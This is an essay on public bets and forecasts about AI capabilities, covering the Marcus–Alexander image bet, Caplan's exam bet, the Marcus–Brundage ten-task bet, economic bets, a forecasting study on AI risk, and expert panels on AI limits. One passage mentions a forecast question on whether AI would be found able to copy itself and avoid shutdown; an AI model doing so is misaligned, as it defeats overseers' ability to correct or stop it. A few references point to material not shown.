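A model that fails nine times out of ten has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on three or more of the five prompts, so it would probably have won Alexander the bet. Vitor noticed soon after agreeing that counting the best of ten made the task too easy, but he did not try to withdraw. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, so its result is stronger evidence than a narrow win would have been.

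Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that image generators had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He also asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. But it did get a new prompt right, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it.

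Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. His own post had included a more complicated picture that the model got wrong. So he and Marcus largely agreed about what the model could do. They disagreed about the word "master". Alexander had used it to describe the bet, but the bet's terms did not define it.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the terms should have also included unseen prompts of similar difficulty. The Ramanujan Machine (2026) mathematics challenge used another method to guard against contamination. In July 2026, it published formulas whose proofs its organisers knew but kept encrypted until entries closed. A model could not have learned those proofs from the organisers, though someone else might have published one.

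Marcus predicted that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in under an hour. That is a good start on a test, but someone who tries a hundred prompts in an hour will probably find a failure even if the model gets 98% of such prompts right. The prediction would be clearer if it included a failure rate above which Marcus wins, measured on a set of prompts that a third person writes in advance.

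### A bet on exams

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm in early 2023, and it got a D. He thought the excitement about AI resembled "a mass hysteria", and he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly underdeliver. Barnett, then at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that an AI would do much better by 30 January 2029. Under the terms Caplan set out in *AI Bet!*, an AI of Barnett's choice must get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each. Caplan marks the exams, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an exam he considers flawed.

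Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and got 73 out of 100, an A, equivalent to the fourth-highest score in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He didn't concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

In the same post he said he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams independently had an even chance of an A, the chance of five or more would be 7 in 64, or 11%. On those figures, his confidence of winning fell from about 89% to about 12% after a single exam. But he wrote down these expectations only after seeing GPT-4's result, so hindsight may have affected them. The bet itself recorded only that he thought he was more likely to win than to lose.

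Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam was in the training data. Friends told him it was not, but he checked anyway. For *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he gave GPT-4 the first exam from a course he had never taught before. It got the highest score in the class, and he called it "the real deal."

Letting one side mark the test is usually a bad idea. Caplan knew which answers were GPT-4's, and some readers thought his politics affected his marking. For instance, GPT-4 lost points for not saying that the purpose of an experiment with a universal basic income would be to convince its supporters that they are wrong. In this case, though, the flaw makes the result more convincing, because Caplan gave GPT-4 an A even though he had bet $500 against it.

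He also responded well to losing. He said which assumption had failed, tested the obvious excuse and reported the result even though it went against him. But an exam is a narrow test of his original view that AI was overrated. One reader replied that answering exam questions has little economic value, and Caplan could have consistently kept much of his scepticism about AI in the workplace.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

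Marcus made a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, listed ten tasks, starting with those an ordinary adult might manage:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
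3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books of Pulitzer quality with little or no human help.
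8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize with little or no human help.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems, and each should take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work. A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide, and may count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it.

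If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks. At those stakes Brundage should be at least 91% sure of winning (20/22). The same stakes would suit Marcus even if he thought he had only a 10% chance, so they reveal little about his confidence, and the two men add a note warning readers not to infer it from them. They have also promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the result affects only who chooses the charities.

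On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote, without going through the tasks one by one, that the number AI had solved still looked to be "approximately zero". The strongest evidence against this count concerns the fourth, ninth and tenth tasks.

For video games, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June after about 50 hours of play. But *FireRed* is an old game with many published guides, so this doesn't show that a model can learn almost any new game within hours. For proofs, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI released its ten August mathematical results with Lean versions. Alpöge and Claude did the same for the Riemann hypothesis. These proofs were new, but the tenth task is to convert other people's proofs. After a discussion between Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, Marcus and Brundage defined success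 as 20 correct conversions out of 20, in different areas of mathematics. They also limited the proofs to those that rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them.

The ninth task is harder to judge. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month as Marcus's post, but there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. The judges would have to decide whether a famous theorem is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and how much human involvement counts as "little". "Approximately zero" is defensible if words like "reliably", "arbitrary" and "almost any" are read strictly, though few professional programmers would pass the sixth task on that reading. A looser reading might allow two or three tasks.

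The threshold for winning the bet is a larger problem. Only six of the ten tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so Brundage needs at least two of the last four. If models can do the first six and convert any proof into symbolic form by the end of 2027, but can't do the other three, they would score seven and Marcus would win, even though they had passed every test he set at the level of ordinary people. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, and on a related question they gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030.

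The bet would be more informative with a probability for each task. Marcus came close to this for 2025, when he predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks by the end of the year. *2025 in AI predictions* also quotes him as saying he "wouldn't be shocked" if none were solved. He and Brundage could still each record a probability for each of the ten tasks before the judges meet.

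### Bets about money

Some bets that look like tests of AI are about something else. In 2025 the activist Remmelt bet $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. His opponent was a trader called Marcus, who is not Gary Marcus. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, defined a crash as any two of the following:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
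- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025. By early 2026 both AI companies had passed their thresholds for both years, so Remmelt could no longer win, and the trader asked to be paid.

Remmelt still expected a crash. He had thought from the start that it would most plausibly hit investment, and that customers might keep paying for subscriptions. But he could win the bet only if revenue collapsed at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the terms did not match his forecast. They had even less to do with what models can do, since a company can go bankrupt with an excellent model that costs too much to run, or thrive with a mediocre one.

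A bet from August 2026 has much more precise terms, but it is also about the economy. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person grows by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. The odds imply a 20% probability of such growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) names the official data series and measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession won't count. It also specifies which estimate to use in a close case and excludes AI systems from the population, even if official statistics come to include them. The parties left only the choice of an arbiter for later.

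If Moll wins, that wouldn't prove a limit on AI's abilities. Growth could stay below 15% because models are weak, but it could also be held back by regulations, power shortages or companies that are slow to adopt AI.

### Looking for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side in a dispute. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes about the dangers of AI through an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together, agreeing beforehand on what each result would mean. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 of the 22 participants were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by others in the effective altruism community. The other 11 were sceptical of the danger, and nine of them were superforecasters.

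They debated for eight weeks whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse humanity never recovers from. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to give the risk attention, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

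Participants proposed questions that would have an answer by 2030. To score a question, the researchers needed to know how likely a participant thought a "yes" was, and what she would then believe about catastrophe after a "yes" and after a "no". For example, a worried participant at 25% might think a "yes" has a 20% chance and would lower her forecast to 6.2%, while a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Her average forecast afterwards is the same as before:

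0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A person who reasons consistently cannot expect to become less worried, because if she did, she should be less worried already. A question scored well if its answers would change her level of worry a lot, in either direction. A second score measured how much the answer should narrow the disagreement between a sceptic and a worried participant.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical disagreeing pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

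Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain this. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, so many milestones in AI capability were weak cruxes. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

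A test of one limit can do better than this because the task closely matches the claim. If the essay from the archive succeeded, it would shift the woman's confidence in that limit by 46 points, but it would give her almost no evidence about human extinction.

### Letting a panel decide

Some limits are hard to turn into a single task. In its survey of August and September 2025, LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that each of seven weaknesses was still a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its researchers had taken the weaknesses from panellists' own written answers to an earlier question. The median predictions were:

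| Weakness | Predicted share of experts calling it serious in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what it doesn't know, and guiding its own learning) | 55% |
| Generalisation to unfamiliar tasks | 50% |
| Embodiment (acting in the physical world) | 50% |
| Invented facts | 35% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

The experts disagreed. For embodiment, the middle half of their predictions ranged from 30% to 75%. Many who worried about metacognition saw no way to train it with current methods. Those who didn't see memory as a serious problem expected ordinary engineering to fix it.

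Using the panel's later opinion means nobody has to invent a perfect test of metacognition now. But "serious" has no fixed meaning, and the panel may change its standard as models improve. In 2030, experts might call a model's memory a serious limitation because it forgets details after a month of work, even though in 2025 they would have been delighted with a memory that lasted a day. The same experts may also be judging their own earlier predictions.

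The percentages are also easy to misread. A figure of 55% for metacognition is a predicted share of votes, not a 55% chance that the limitation will remain. Suppose an expert thinks there is an even chance of a breakthrough. She expects 5% of the panel to call the problem serious if it happens, and 95% if it doesn't. She may answer 50%, although she is sure the share won't be close to that. The institute first reported the answers to a similar question as probabilities, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

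Pairing each question with a fixed task would solve much of this. For metacognition, a model could answer 1,000 new questions and state its confidence in each answer. The panel would agree in 2025 on how closely the model's confidence has to match its results, so later changes in anyone's standards would not affect the score.

### Where to find limits worth testing

For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what stops AI from automating most mental work. They largely chose experts who think larger versions of today's language models will be enough to do this. The resulting list is useful for testing because even these optimists regarded the weaknesses as real, though it may leave out limits that only sceptics believe in. The table gives the six limits that AISI describes in its summary, the signs of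 progress it suggests, and what a test would still have to specify.

| Limit | Sign of progress | Still to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Winning contests that no computer can grade, such as essay prizes | Which prize, and whether the judges know the author |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Completing longer tasks in METR's tests | The length, the success rate and the type of work |
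| Messy real settings | Doing well in field trials, such as running a vending machine, on which Claude failed to make a profit | The starting money, the period and who may step in |
| Reliability | Inventing fewer facts and making fewer errors in long chains of reasoning | The error rate that counts as a pass |
| Learning on the job | Using long histories well, or usefully updating itself outside a laboratory | How much experience it gets, and what it should then do better |
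| Original insight | More confirmed hypotheses, or AI-written papers in leading journals | Who chose the question and who wrote the paper |

Planned Obsolescence shows one way to choose tasks of the right difficulty. In January 2026, it named two for each of five fields, one that it thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence scored all ten in mid-August:

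| Field | Easier task (80%) | Result | Harder task (20%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not done | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
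| Designing games | Make a simple story game lasting two hours | Probably done | Make an excellent one, or a ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Setting an easier and a harder task in each field tests forecasts of both fast and slow progress. Failure on all the easier tasks by December would count against someone who expects fast progress, and success on most of the harder ones would count against someone who expects slow progress. With more than four months left, models had already done about three of the five easier tasks and arguably one of the five harder ones.

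The unclear cases were forecasts with ambiguous wording. AI seemed to have all the skills needed to plan a birthday party from start to finish, but no one had documented it doing so, and two AI models that helped with the scoring disagreed about that forecast. In mathematics, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper by itself. Planned Obsolescence counted this forecast as beaten in spirit because it was mainly meant to be about the mathematics. But a sceptic who had bet against an AI-written paper could fairly refuse to pay until a journal accepted one.
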